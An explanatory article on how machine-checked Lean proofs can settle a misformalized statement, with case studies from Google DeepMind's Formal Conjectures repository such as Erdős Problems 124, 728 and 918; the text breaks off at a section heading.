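# Unexpectedly Easy Machine Proofs as a Sign of a Wrong Formal Statement

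## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and what can still be wrong?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, claims and proofs in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Humans used to write nearly all of these proofs, but many are now written by provers, which are automated systems that take a formal claim and search for a proof the proof assistant will accept. Mathematicians have begun to give provers whole lists of open problems, and provers have solved some of them. In a few cases, the prover suspiciously quickly returned a short proof for a question that experts believed to be hard. The proof passed every check, but somebody then noticed that the formal version of the question did not express what its author had meant.

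The largest of these lists is Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open repository of research problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing it, reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Each entry is a formal statement, a claim written in the proof assistant's language. It is meant to express an intended statement, the claim that the person posing the problem had in mind, as far as experts can establish it. A machine-checked proof gives very strong assurance that the formal statement is true, but no assurance that it matches the intended one.

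### A theorem in three lines

The repository uses Lean, a proof assistant that is also an ordinary programming language. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean reference manual. Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Here is a small theorem:

```
theorem lt_double (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) :
    n < n + n := by
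  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces a natural number `n` and a hypothesis `h` that `n` is greater than 0. The second line claims that `n` is smaller than its double. The third line holds `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning. An open problem in Formal Conjectures has the same form, a complete statement followed by `sorry`. (Some problems also ask for a value, and have a second gap for it.) The prover has to replace `sorry` with a proof. Here the word `omega` is enough. It calls a tactic, a small proof-building program, for simple arithmetic on whole numbers.

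Tactics are software and can have bugs, so Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Every tactic must produce a proof term, an explicit record of the whole argument, which a separate program called the kernel checks. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any incorrect proof it produces, as the Lean manual also notes. The kernel applies the same check whether a proof term came from a person or from a language model making thousands of random attempts.

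The kernel also allows a proof to use axioms, which the command `#print axioms lt_double` lists. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, all stated in the Lean manual. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient by that relation. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. The placeholder `sorry` uses another axiom, `sorryAx`, which gives a "proof" of any statement, so `sorryAx` appears in the list if the theorem, or any lemma it depends on directly or indirectly, has a gap filled by `sorry`.

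The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Formal Conjectures* links to a discussion of one exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed. The main defence is to have several people write kernels independently, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that running either one alone would not reveal. Slides from Lean (2026) list the reference kernel in C++, two more in Rust and one in Lean.

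### What the checks leave out

All of this concerns whether a proof establishes the formal statement. Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended one, because the intended statement exists outside Lean, in a paper, on a website, or in what specialists take for granted.

The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs describes a series of increasingly strict checks, from the tick marks in the editor to defences against deliberately malicious files, and lists what the reader still has to trust after each one. Stricter checks shorten that list, but even with the strictest, the reader has to trust that the formal statement is the right one.

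Two tools near the top of that ladder, SafeVerify and Comparator, guard against a submitted file that alters the theorem, or a definition underneath it, and then proves the altered version. According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify compares the submission with the original file and confirms that it proves a theorem of the same name and content, leaves the fixed definitions unchanged, and uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator, according to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, gives a similar guarantee and also builds the submission inside a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot tamper with the original statement.

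If the original statement is wrong, though, a proof of it will pass both. *Formal Conjectures* calls such a statement a misformalization, meaning that it does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. When somebody formalizes a known theorem along with its proof, the proof tests the statement, since a missing hypothesis usually makes the argument break at the step that needs it. Open problems are especially prone to misformalization because they have no proof to test the statement. The maintainers warn on Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page that subtle inaccuracies can arise for this reason, and they rely on human review and periodic runs of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, to find them.

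### Too weak, too strong, vacuous

The three-line theorem can show the main ways of going wrong. Its intended statement is that every positive whole number is smaller than its double.

If the formalizer types `n ≤ n + n` instead of `n < n + n`, the resulting statement is true, but it would be true even if the intended claim were false. Such a statement is too weak, and a proof of it may not establish anything of interest.

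Now suppose the hypothesis is written as `n < 0`. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so no `n` satisfies it, and the theorem holds whatever its conclusion. One could replace the second line with `n = n + 1` and still prove the theorem. The statement is vacuous, meaning it is true only because no object satisfies its hypotheses.

Or suppose the formalizer forgets the hypothesis altogether. The theorem then also covers `n = 0`, where it becomes 0 < 0. This version is too strong, meaning that it asserts more than anyone intended, and it is false for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. A prover can find a disproof, which is a machine-checked proof of the negation.

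On a hard problem, these slips make a prover more likely to return an easy result that doesn't settle the intended statement. A weak or vacuous formal statement is easier to prove, and an overly strong one is easier to disprove. Let *I* be the intended statement and *F* the formal one. If *I* implies *F* but not the reverse, *F* is too weak. Proving *F* then leaves *I* open, while disproving *F* would refute *I*. If *F* implies *I* but not the reverse, *F* is too strong. Disproving *F* then leaves *I* open, while proving *F* would prove *I*.

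Some errors turn the formal statement into a neighbouring problem that is about as hard as the intended one, so it is no easier to prove or disprove. This seems to be common. *Formal Conjectures* reports 14 unfaithful statements in an audit of 100 from the repository, mostly solved problems and supporting lemmas. Three of the 14 weakened the intended claim, and four were unprovable as written. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. The paper treats 14 as a lower bound, which is sensible because an audit can miss errors.

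Competition problems have had the same trouble, although they are far easier to state. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked miniF2F, a set of 488 such problems that developers have long used to score provers. They found 16 formal statements that nobody could prove, some because of a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Many others were easier than the original problem, for instance because the formalizer had added a helpful assumption or restricted the problem to non-negative real numbers. In all, they corrected over 300 Lean statements. The easier statements matter more for benchmark scores, because a prover that proves one gets credit for a problem it did not solve.

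### Where the errors come from

The direction of an error affects what a prover will find, and who can fix the error depends partly on its origin. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations by origin into three levels and divides those levels into six types.

| Level | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the informal text is accurate and explicit | Syntactic | The formalizer misjudges how Lean parses an expression |
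| | Semantic | The formalizer misjudges what a Lean type or operator means |
| | Misrepresentation | The formal version has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a hypothesis that the text contains |
| Underspecified: the informal text is accurate but lacks detail | Implicit conventions | The text omits a condition that specialists take for granted |
| Source: the informal text is not as intended | Reporting | The problem changed as later authors repeated it, usually through a typo |
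| | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error or omission |

Errors lower in the table are less the formalizer's fault. They are also harder for a Lean expert who does not know the field to fix, because a misplaced bracket is visible in the code, unlike a missing convention. Most of the errors that contributors have fixed so far are misrepresentation or semantic errors.

A misplaced bracket can still change the meaning of a formal statement. Erdős Problem 1054 is the question of whether the upper limit of a certain ratio f(n)/n is infinite. In the first formal version, a bracket closed one step too late, which changed the question to whether f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. The ratio never equals infinity, because f(n) is a whole number, but the file compiled despite the error.

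One example of a misrepresentation is the formalization of Erdős Problem 944, which asks for a graph with certain properties. The formalizer fixed the set of vertices in advance, but the problem allows any vertex set.

Implicit conventions are harder to notice. Suppose A and B are sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. One question on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems is whether some element of A and some element of B must have a composite sum. The first formal version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and their only sum is 2, which is prime, so the formal statement is false. Green's question is implicitly about large N, as any number theorist would assume, and the corrected version makes that explicit.

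The six types are rough, and an error can fit more than one. Erdős Problem 128 is trivial if one reads "subgraph" where Erdős meant "induced subgraph" (a subgraph that includes every edge of the original graph between its vertices). *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an implicit convention but notes that it could equally be a reporting error, because Erdős's 1993 paper includes the word "induced".

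### A property that no polynomial has

One semantic error from the repository is short enough to follow all the way through. A contributor wanted to define what it means for a polynomial with integer coefficients to have only odd coefficients, as 1 + 3x + 5x² does. The first version was:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In words, the formal statement is that for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd. This sounds like exactly what the contributor wanted.

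The problem is `f.coeff i`. On paper, 1 + 3x + 5x² has three coefficients, but in Mathlib every polynomial has a coefficient at every index, and a Mathlib lemma states that those above the degree are all 0. The coefficients of 1 + 3x + 5x² are therefore 1, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Since zero is even, the definition fails for this polynomial at i = 3 and for any other polynomial at the first index past its degree, so no polynomial has the property.

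Any theorem that assumes the property is then vacuous. Borwein, Dobrowolski and Mossinghoff (2007), in *Lehmer’s problem for polynomials with odd coefficients*, give an idea of what that could cost. They take a polynomial f with n coefficients, all odd, and no cyclotomic factor (a factor whose roots are roots of unity). They prove a lower bound on its Mahler measure M(f), a number that measures how far the roots of f lie outside the unit circle:

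log M(f) ≥ (log 5 / 4)(1 − 1/n).

The paper takes twenty pages in the *Annals of Mathematics*. With the faulty definition, a prover could prove the formal version in a few lines. The coefficient just past the degree is odd by hypothesis but 0 by the Mathlib lemma, and the theorem's conclusion follows from this contradiction. The same argument would prove the opposite inequality, and the kernel would be correct to accept both proofs.

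The repair changes one phrase, from "for every i" to "for every i up to the degree of f":

```
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The definition also correctly excludes the zero polynomial, because Mathlib assigns it degree 0 and its coefficient at index 0 is even.

The effect of a faulty definition depends on how the statement uses it. When `HasOddCoeffs` is a hypothesis, the theorem becomes vacuous and easy to prove. The same mistake makes the answer trivially no if a problem asks whether a polynomial with the property exists.

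A second definition in the repository shows both effects. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements one can reach with at most n generators stays below C·n^d. The first formal version required this for every n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, for the identity element, but C·0^d is 0 unless d = 0. So d must be 0, which bounds the count by a constant, and only finite groups satisfy the definition. A theorem of Gromov states that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent (roughly, almost commutative). Under the faulty definition, it would be trivial to prove that polynomial growth implies virtual nilpotence, since only finite groups would qualify. The converse would be false, because the integers under addition are virtually nilpotent and infinite.

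### Subtraction and division

The coefficient trap is one example of a more general problem. Lean functions must return a value for every input, even where a mathematician would call the result undefined. In those cases Mathlib uses a conventional value, usually 0, which Lean users call a junk value.

The two best-known cases are subtraction and division. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean cuts subtraction off at zero, and 2 − 5 is 0. The claim that n − 1 < n for every natural number n is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because at n = 0 it becomes 0 < 0. Division by zero also gives 0. The claim that 1/x is never 0 for a real number x is then false in Lean, and the equation 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0. Division of natural numbers also rounds down, so (1/2)·2 is 0 if the numbers are naturals and 1 if they are rationals.

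These conventions don't make Lean's logic inconsistent, and they save a great deal of work. In a January 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's discussions, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave as the canonical example (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds even when c = 0, so nobody has to prove that c is nonzero before using it. Wayne notes in *divide by zero* that many theorem provers define 1/0 as 0. The conventions cause trouble when an informal problem excludes a case only because an expression is undefined there. A prover that tries small values will often start with x = 0, which a reader never considers in a question about 1/x. Formalizers can avoid most of these cases by stating the problem over the integers, where subtraction behaves normally, or by writing out the hypothesis (b ≤ a, or x ≠ 0) that the informal text left implicit.

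## What happened with Erdős Problem 124?

Most of the errors above arose when someone translated a problem into Lean. The trouble with Erdős Problem 124 started earlier, in two papers from 1997. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many open problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on the website Erdős Problems, and Formal Conjectures takes many of its statements from there. Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers.

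### The proof and the first reactions

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the repository's statement of the problem to Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic. Aristotle returned a complete Lean proof within hours. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Aristotle had reached the equivalent of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier that year. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the statement was "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture" on the problem's page. It also quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev, who posted on X that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

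On the morning of 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) wrote on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Aristotle had proved the problem "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that two checks had to come first. Someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the formal statement was correct, and someone had to make sure that the literature did not already contain a solution. He had not read the statement carefully but suspected that something was wrong with it. If both checks passed, he would consider the proof a very rare event. He also remarked on how short the proof was, which started an argument about what one can conclude from a short proof.

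Bloom replied about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct and settled a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. The solution was so short that Bloom compared the problem to those in mathematical competitions. He would not have been surprised if it had appeared in one, in which case Aristotle might have seen something like it in training. He was also not impressed that the problem had been open for almost thirty years, since he doubted that anyone had seriously thought about it. He had not tried it himself when he added it to the website.

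According to Terence Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, and nobody noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. Mindplex printed Tao's explanation in the same article as Tenev's post.

By 2 December Aristotle had also solved Erdős Problem 481. Bloom wrote in Nguyễn's thread that both problems were "on the easy end", and he expected the AI systems of the time to contribute nothing new on almost all the others.

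### Two versions of one question

For a whole-number base d and a starting exponent k, P(d, k) is the set of all sums of distinct powers dⁱ with i ≥ k. For example, the sums in P(3, 0) use the powers 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The set contains 4 = 3 + 1 and 10 = 9 + 1, but not 2 or 6, which would need the same power twice. P(3, 0) consists of the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. P(3, 1) excludes the power 3⁰ = 1, so the last base-3 digit of its members must be 0.

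Both versions start from finitely many different bases d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, that satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. (Base 2 would make the question pointless, since every number has a binary expansion.)

- The easy version is whether one can write every sufficiently large integer as a sum a₁ + … + aᵣ, where each aᵢ is either 0 or a member of P(dᵢ, 0).
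- The harder version adds the hypothesis that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. The question is then whether, for every k ≥ 1, one can write every sufficiently large integer in the same way using P(dᵢ, k).

*Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) conjectured the harder version and proved it for the bases 3, 4 and 7. The paper calls a sequence complete if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct terms from it. Mathematicians already knew that products of powers of two coprime numbers form complete sequences, and the paper considers the same question for pure powers. The easy version comes from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997, which Bloom calls "reasonably obscure".

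Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the documentation page for the Lean file, now has a theorem for each version. Their conclusions differ in one character:

```
∀ᶠ (n : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0
∀ᶠ (n : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
```

The opening symbols mean "for all sufficiently large n", and `D` is the finite set of bases. The theorem for the harder version also requires that `k` is not 0 and that the greatest common divisor of `D` is 1.

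Even the condition on the reciprocals is easy to get wrong. *Open-access mathematical research insights* has a copy of the problem's page in which every term of the sum is 1/(dᵣ − 1), with the last base in place of the i-th, so the sum is r/(dᵣ − 1). The bases are r different whole numbers, all at least 3, so the largest, dᵣ, is at least r + 2. The sum is then at most r/(r + 1), which is less than 1. No set of bases would satisfy the hypothesis, and both versions would be vacuous. A human reader corrects the subscript without noticing it, and the Lean version has the correct one.

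### Brown's criterion and the easy proof

Brown's criterion applies to a sequence of positive integers that starts at 1 and never decreases. If each later term is at most 1 plus the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the sequence, with each term used at most once.

The proof is a short induction. Let S be the sum of the first n terms, and suppose these terms can make every integer from 0 to S. Let x be the next term. Adding x to each of those sums gives every integer from x to S + x. Since x is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges, so the first n + 1 terms can make every integer from 0 to S + x. The induction starts with the single term 1, which makes 0 and 1, and the range grows without limit.

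To apply this to the easy version, list all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, including one copy of 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, 243. Each term after the three 1s passes the test:

| Next term | Sum of the earlier terms | Largest next term the criterion allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
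| 16 | 26 | 27 |
| 27 | 42 | 43 |
| 49 | 69 | 70 |
| 64 | 118 | 119 |
| 81 | 182 | 183 |
| 243 | 263 | 264 |

The number 15, for instance, is (9 + 1) + 4 + 1, where 9 + 1 comes from base 3, 4 from base 4 and the last 1 from base 7.

The condition on the reciprocals guarantees that the test never fails. Let x be the next term, greater than 1, and take one of the bases d. The powers of d below x are 1, d, d², …, dᵐ for some m, and the next power dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x. By the formula for a geometric series,

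1 + d + … + dᵐ = (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Over all the bases, the earlier terms add up to at least (x − 1) times the sum of the numbers 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1 by hypothesis, so the earlier terms add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. This proves the easy version for every positive integer, while Erdős asked only about the large ones.

The condition on the reciprocals is also necessary. Google DeepMind attributes this observation to Carl Pomerance, as reported in the 1996 paper. Suppose the reciprocals add up to some s less than 1. By a standard theorem on simultaneous approximation, we can choose one power of each base so that the chosen powers are arbitrarily large and almost the same size. Let x be the smallest of these. For each base d, the powers below x add up to about x/(d − 1), so all the powers below x together add up to about sx. Integers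 between sx and x then cannot be formed, because the powers below x add up to too little and every other power is too large.

### Why the units digit matters

The harder version removes the 1s, so Brown's criterion fails at the first step. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of distinct terms equals 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15. The induction worked because each range of reachable numbers had no gaps, but now every range has gaps near the bottom.

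Each gap among the small sums has a matching gap near the largest sum. If a finite list of terms adds up to T, choosing terms that add up to n leaves out terms that add up to T − n, so n is reachable exactly when T − n is. The nine terms below 243 add up to 260. No selection of them adds up to 18, so none adds up to 260 − 18 = 242. All other terms are greater than 242, so 242 has no representation of the required kind. The same reasoning rules out some later numbers, including 581.

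None of this refutes the harder version, which is only about sufficiently large integers. But a proof has to show that the gaps eventually stop, and a new term x can only fill the gaps near the top of the previous range if that range extends far enough past x. Let p₃, p₄ and p₇ be the smallest powers of 3, 4 and 7 that are at least x. The terms below x then exceed x by

(p₃ − x)/2 + (p₄ − x)/3 + (p₇ − x)/6 − 4.

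At x = 243 the three powers are 243, 256 and 343, and the excess is only 17. How small the excess can get for large x depends on how close together a power of 3, a power of 4 and a power of 7 can be. This doesn't matter in the easy version, because the corresponding excess never falls below −1, which is all Brown's criterion requires.

The condition on common factors is also necessary once the 1s are excluded, though not when they are allowed. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on the reciprocals, which add up to about 1.05. But all their powers with exponent 1 or higher are multiples of 3, so every sum is too.

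### What Erdős left out

The easy version therefore lacks two conditions from 1996, the one on common factors and the one requiring exponents to start at 1 or higher. Dropping the exponent condition must have made the problem easy. That condition limits which powers one may use in the sum, and without it every base supplies a 1, so Brown's criterion applies. The condition on common factors is a hypothesis, so dropping it makes the statement stronger and cannot have made it easier to prove.

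It is less clear what Erdős meant in 1997, and the problem's page, as copied in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, notes some ambiguity about how he asked the question there. If he allowed exponent 0, the answer is yes by the argument above. If he meant exponents from 1 upwards and intended no condition on common factors, the answer is no, because the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 are a counterexample. The problem is hard only if he intended both of the 1996 conditions without stating either.

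In Nguyễn's thread, Bloom suggested that Erdős may have known the easy argument and been thinking of the harder version, but miswritten it in the two collections. He called this pure speculation and pointed out that if Erdős and his co-authors had known the easy argument in 1996, it would be strange for their paper not to mention it.

The 1996 conjecture also omitted a condition. Melfi (2004), in *On certain positive integer sequences*, reports a remark by Ronald Graham, who coauthored the conjecture, that the set of bases must be finite, which the text does not state explicitly. Melfi gave counterexamples with infinite sets. Google DeepMind includes his construction, in which the sum of the reciprocals can be arbitrarily small and the bases together still represent every sufficiently large integer. The claim that the reciprocals must add up to at least 1 is therefore false for infinite sets.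 The Lean theorems avoid this problem because they declare `D` as a `Finset`, Lean's type for finite sets.

### The separate mistake in the Lean file

Buzzard's suspicion about the formal statement was right, but the mistake was a separate one. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement Alexeev used initially had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not rely on.

Such a hypothesis can make a statement too weak. If Aristotle's argument had depended on it, part of the easy version would still have been open. But a proof that never uses a hypothesis remains valid when the hypothesis is removed, and Lean can confirm this by checking the same argument against the corrected statement.

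No similar change could make the proof work for the harder version. Aristotle's proof needs the 1s, as any proof by Brown's criterion must, so it fails once the condition on exponents is restored. Someone could have found the extra hypothesis by comparing the Lean file with the website, but finding that Erdős had asked something different in 1996 required comparing his papers with one another.

### Whether it counts as a solution

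There is a good case that Aristotle solved one of Erdős's problems. The easy version is a natural reading of the statement Erdős published twice, and Bloom, who was best placed to judge, accepted the proof as a correct solution to that version. Google DeepMind also lists the easy version as conjectured by Erdős and solved by Alexeev using Aristotle.

The proof also has mathematical content. It does not exploit a junk value or an unsatisfiable hypothesis, and a reader who has never seen Lean can follow it. A user of the Erdős Problems forum, tsaf, soon posted a short description of it for human readers. Together with Pomerance's observation, the proof completely answers a reasonable question by showing that, for a finite set of bases that are all at least 3, every sufficiently large integer has a representation exactly when the sum of 1/(d − 1) over the bases d is at least 1. Apparently nobody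 had combined the two results before.

Bloom had reservations about how much credit the solution deserved. A problem can stay open for decades because nobody looks at it, and his website tries to include every problem Erdős posed, however minor. Joseph Myers made a related point in Nguyễn's thread, that the line between solved and unsolved problems is not sharp. Some "unsolved" problems have a forgotten solution in the literature. Others follow almost immediately from a known result, or have a literal wording that is much easier than the intended question. Problem 124 follows from a known result, and its wording may also be easier than the intended question.

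So it is fair to credit Aristotle with solving the question as Erdős printed it in 1997, but this is little evidence of how it would do on a problem that specialists have tried and failed to solve. Even with the extra hypothesis removed, the formal statement may still have been a misformalization, depending on what Erdős meant. If he meant the easy version, the Lean statement was faithful and the problem was easy, but if he meant the harder one, the formalizer faithfully copied an error in the source.

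### Where the harder version stands

Aristotle's proof appears not to help with the harder version, as Bloom noted at the time. Melfi described that version as open for finite sets in 2004. Google DeepMind lists it as a conjecture of the 1996 authors and credits nobody with solving it.

The same page has an entry for the bases 3, 4 and 7, the one case that Burr and his colleagues proved. Its description allows any number whose digits in the relevant base are all 0 or 1, without requiring the units digit to be 0, so it again describes the easy version. That version follows immediately from Aristotle's theorem because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, and proving it would not reproduce the 1996 paper's result for these bases.

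## Which other easy proofs exposed a faulty statement?

Three other statements written for Formal Conjectures turned out to be much easier than Problem 124. One is true and two are false, and a few lines are enough to prove or disprove each without addressing the difficulty that had kept the intended problem open.

### Erdős Problem 728: a missing upper bound

Suppose a!·b! divides n!. Erdős proved that a + b can then exceed n by at most a constant times log n. Problem 728 is about what happens when one multiplies n! by the extra factor (a + b − n)!, which makes the divisibility easier to achieve. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, traces the question to a 1975 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues. The first formal statement began and ended like this:

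```
∀ (ε C : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (hC : 0 < C), ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  … ∧
  a + b > n + C * Real.log n
```

The whole statement is that for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n, with n positive and a and b both greater than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n.

The proof sets n = 1. Since log 1 = 0, C has no effect, and the last condition only requires a + b > 1. The remaining requirement is that a!·b! divides (a + b − 1)!, which is true whenever a and b have no common factor greater than 1. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then 2!·3! = 12 divides 4! = 24.

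In general, let Q = (a + b − 1)!/(a!·b!). Both aQ and bQ are binomial coefficients, so they are whole numbers. If a and b have no common factor, there are integers u and v with ua + vb = 1, so Q = u(aQ) + v(bQ) is also a whole number. Consecutive numbers have no common factor, so any a greater than ε works with b = a + 1.

This looks like the mistake in Green's question about composite sums, where the first formal version also covered N = 1. But requiring n to be large would not have fixed the statement of Problem 728. If a = n and b = n + 1, then a + b − n = n + 1, and both sides of the divisibility equal n!·(n + 1)!. The excess n + 1 is greater than C log n for large n, and a and b are greater than εn for any ε below 1.

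*Formal Conjectures* classifies the error as mathematical, because the informal source itself left out two conditions, an upper bound on a + b and a requirement that ε be small. The corrected statement has a new first line and a new last line:

```
∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

The opening symbols mean "for all sufficiently small positive ε". The excess a + b − n must now lie strictly between C log n and C′ log n. At n = 1 both bounds are 0, so that shortcut no longer works. For any other fixed n, one can choose C′ close enough to C that no whole number lies between the bounds, so a proof must use arbitrarily large n. For large n, an excess of n + 1 is far above the upper bound.

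The original statement was trivially true with or without the condition on ε, since the proof with n = 1 works for every ε. Adding the upper bound makes the condition necessary. If the maintainers had added only the upper bound, the statement would have become trivially false. At ε = 1, both a and b are greater than n, so a + b is greater than 2n. But if C′ = 1, the upper bound requires a + b to be less than n + log n, which is less than 2n.

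### How two AI systems proved the repaired version

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of Problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, had produced an informal argument, and Aristotle had formalized it. According to Sothanaphan, the problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague at the time, and it was unclear whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős had intended. People on the website's forum agreed to call the proof a partial result and worked out which version they considered the real problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to that version. Its reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

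For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, the theorem gives infinitely many triples that satisfy the divisibility, with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n and both a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n. The bound (1 − ε)n is another way of excluding the trivial examples, so the theorem holds under either repair.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is about a constant times log m. The divisibility then becomes a condition on two binomial coefficients:

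C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

With k = 2, this is true for m = 3, since 10 divides 20, but false for m = 4, since 15 doesn't divide 70. A theorem of Kummer explains the difference. The exponent of a prime p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carry, so 70 is not a multiple of 3 and therefore can't be a multiple of 15.

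The aim is therefore to find an m with many carries in every prime base. Sothanaphan shows that it is enough if, for each prime p, the number of carries is at least the largest exponent of p in any one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. Primes above 2k meet this condition automatically. For a smaller prime, m has roughly log m / log p digits, and on average at least a third of them are large enough to force a carry. The largest exponent is usually much smaller, of the order of log log m. Some values of m are exceptions, but a count over all primes up to 2k shows that, for large M, at least one m between M and 2M is not an exception, and any such m gives a solution.

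None of this is needed for the first formal statement. The repaired problem is still not especially hard by the standards of research mathematics. Sothanaphan describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI without human ideas, and a literature search found no earlier solution. But Carl Pomerance said on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his own 2015 paper, and he then did so. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barreto, one of its co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones.

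### Erdős Problem 918: "exactly" instead of "at most"

Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. For infinite graphs, this number can be infinite. The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁ and then ℵ₂.

Erdős and András Hajnal asked in 1968 whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. Such a graph would need a huge number of colours, but nobody could tell this from any smaller piece of it. When Erdős repeated the problem in 1969, he left out the words "at most" and the word "induced". An internal draft for Formal Conjectures kept to induced subgraphs but required the chromatic number to be exactly ℵ₀.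 The draft and the corrected version differ in one symbol:

```
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀
```

With the equals sign, no such graph exists. Suppose one did, and choose any ℵ₁ of its vertices. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough to colour them. Some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of these vertices, because if each colour appeared on at most ℵ₀, there would be at most ℵ₀ vertices in total. No edge joins two vertices of the same colour, so the ℵ₁ vertices of that colour induce a subgraph with chromatic number 1. But by assumption its chromatic number is ℵ₀, which is a contradiction.

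The argument never uses the chromatic number of the whole graph, which the problem is about. It also works only because of the word "exactly". A subgraph with chromatic number 1 satisfies "at most ℵ₀", so the contradiction disappears in the corrected version. The repository's file marks that version as open.

*Formal Conjectures* credits AlphaProof with finding the trivial solution for induced subgraphs. Commenters on the Erdős Problems website found one for arbitrary subgraphs, which is even easier because one can keep ℵ₁ vertices and discard every edge. The maintainers clarified the ambiguity only after these solutions appeared. With the correction, the missing word "induced" also no longer matters, because removing edges cannot raise the chromatic number. If every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀, then so does every other subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices.

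### The smooth Poincaré conjecture: a missing condition on spaces

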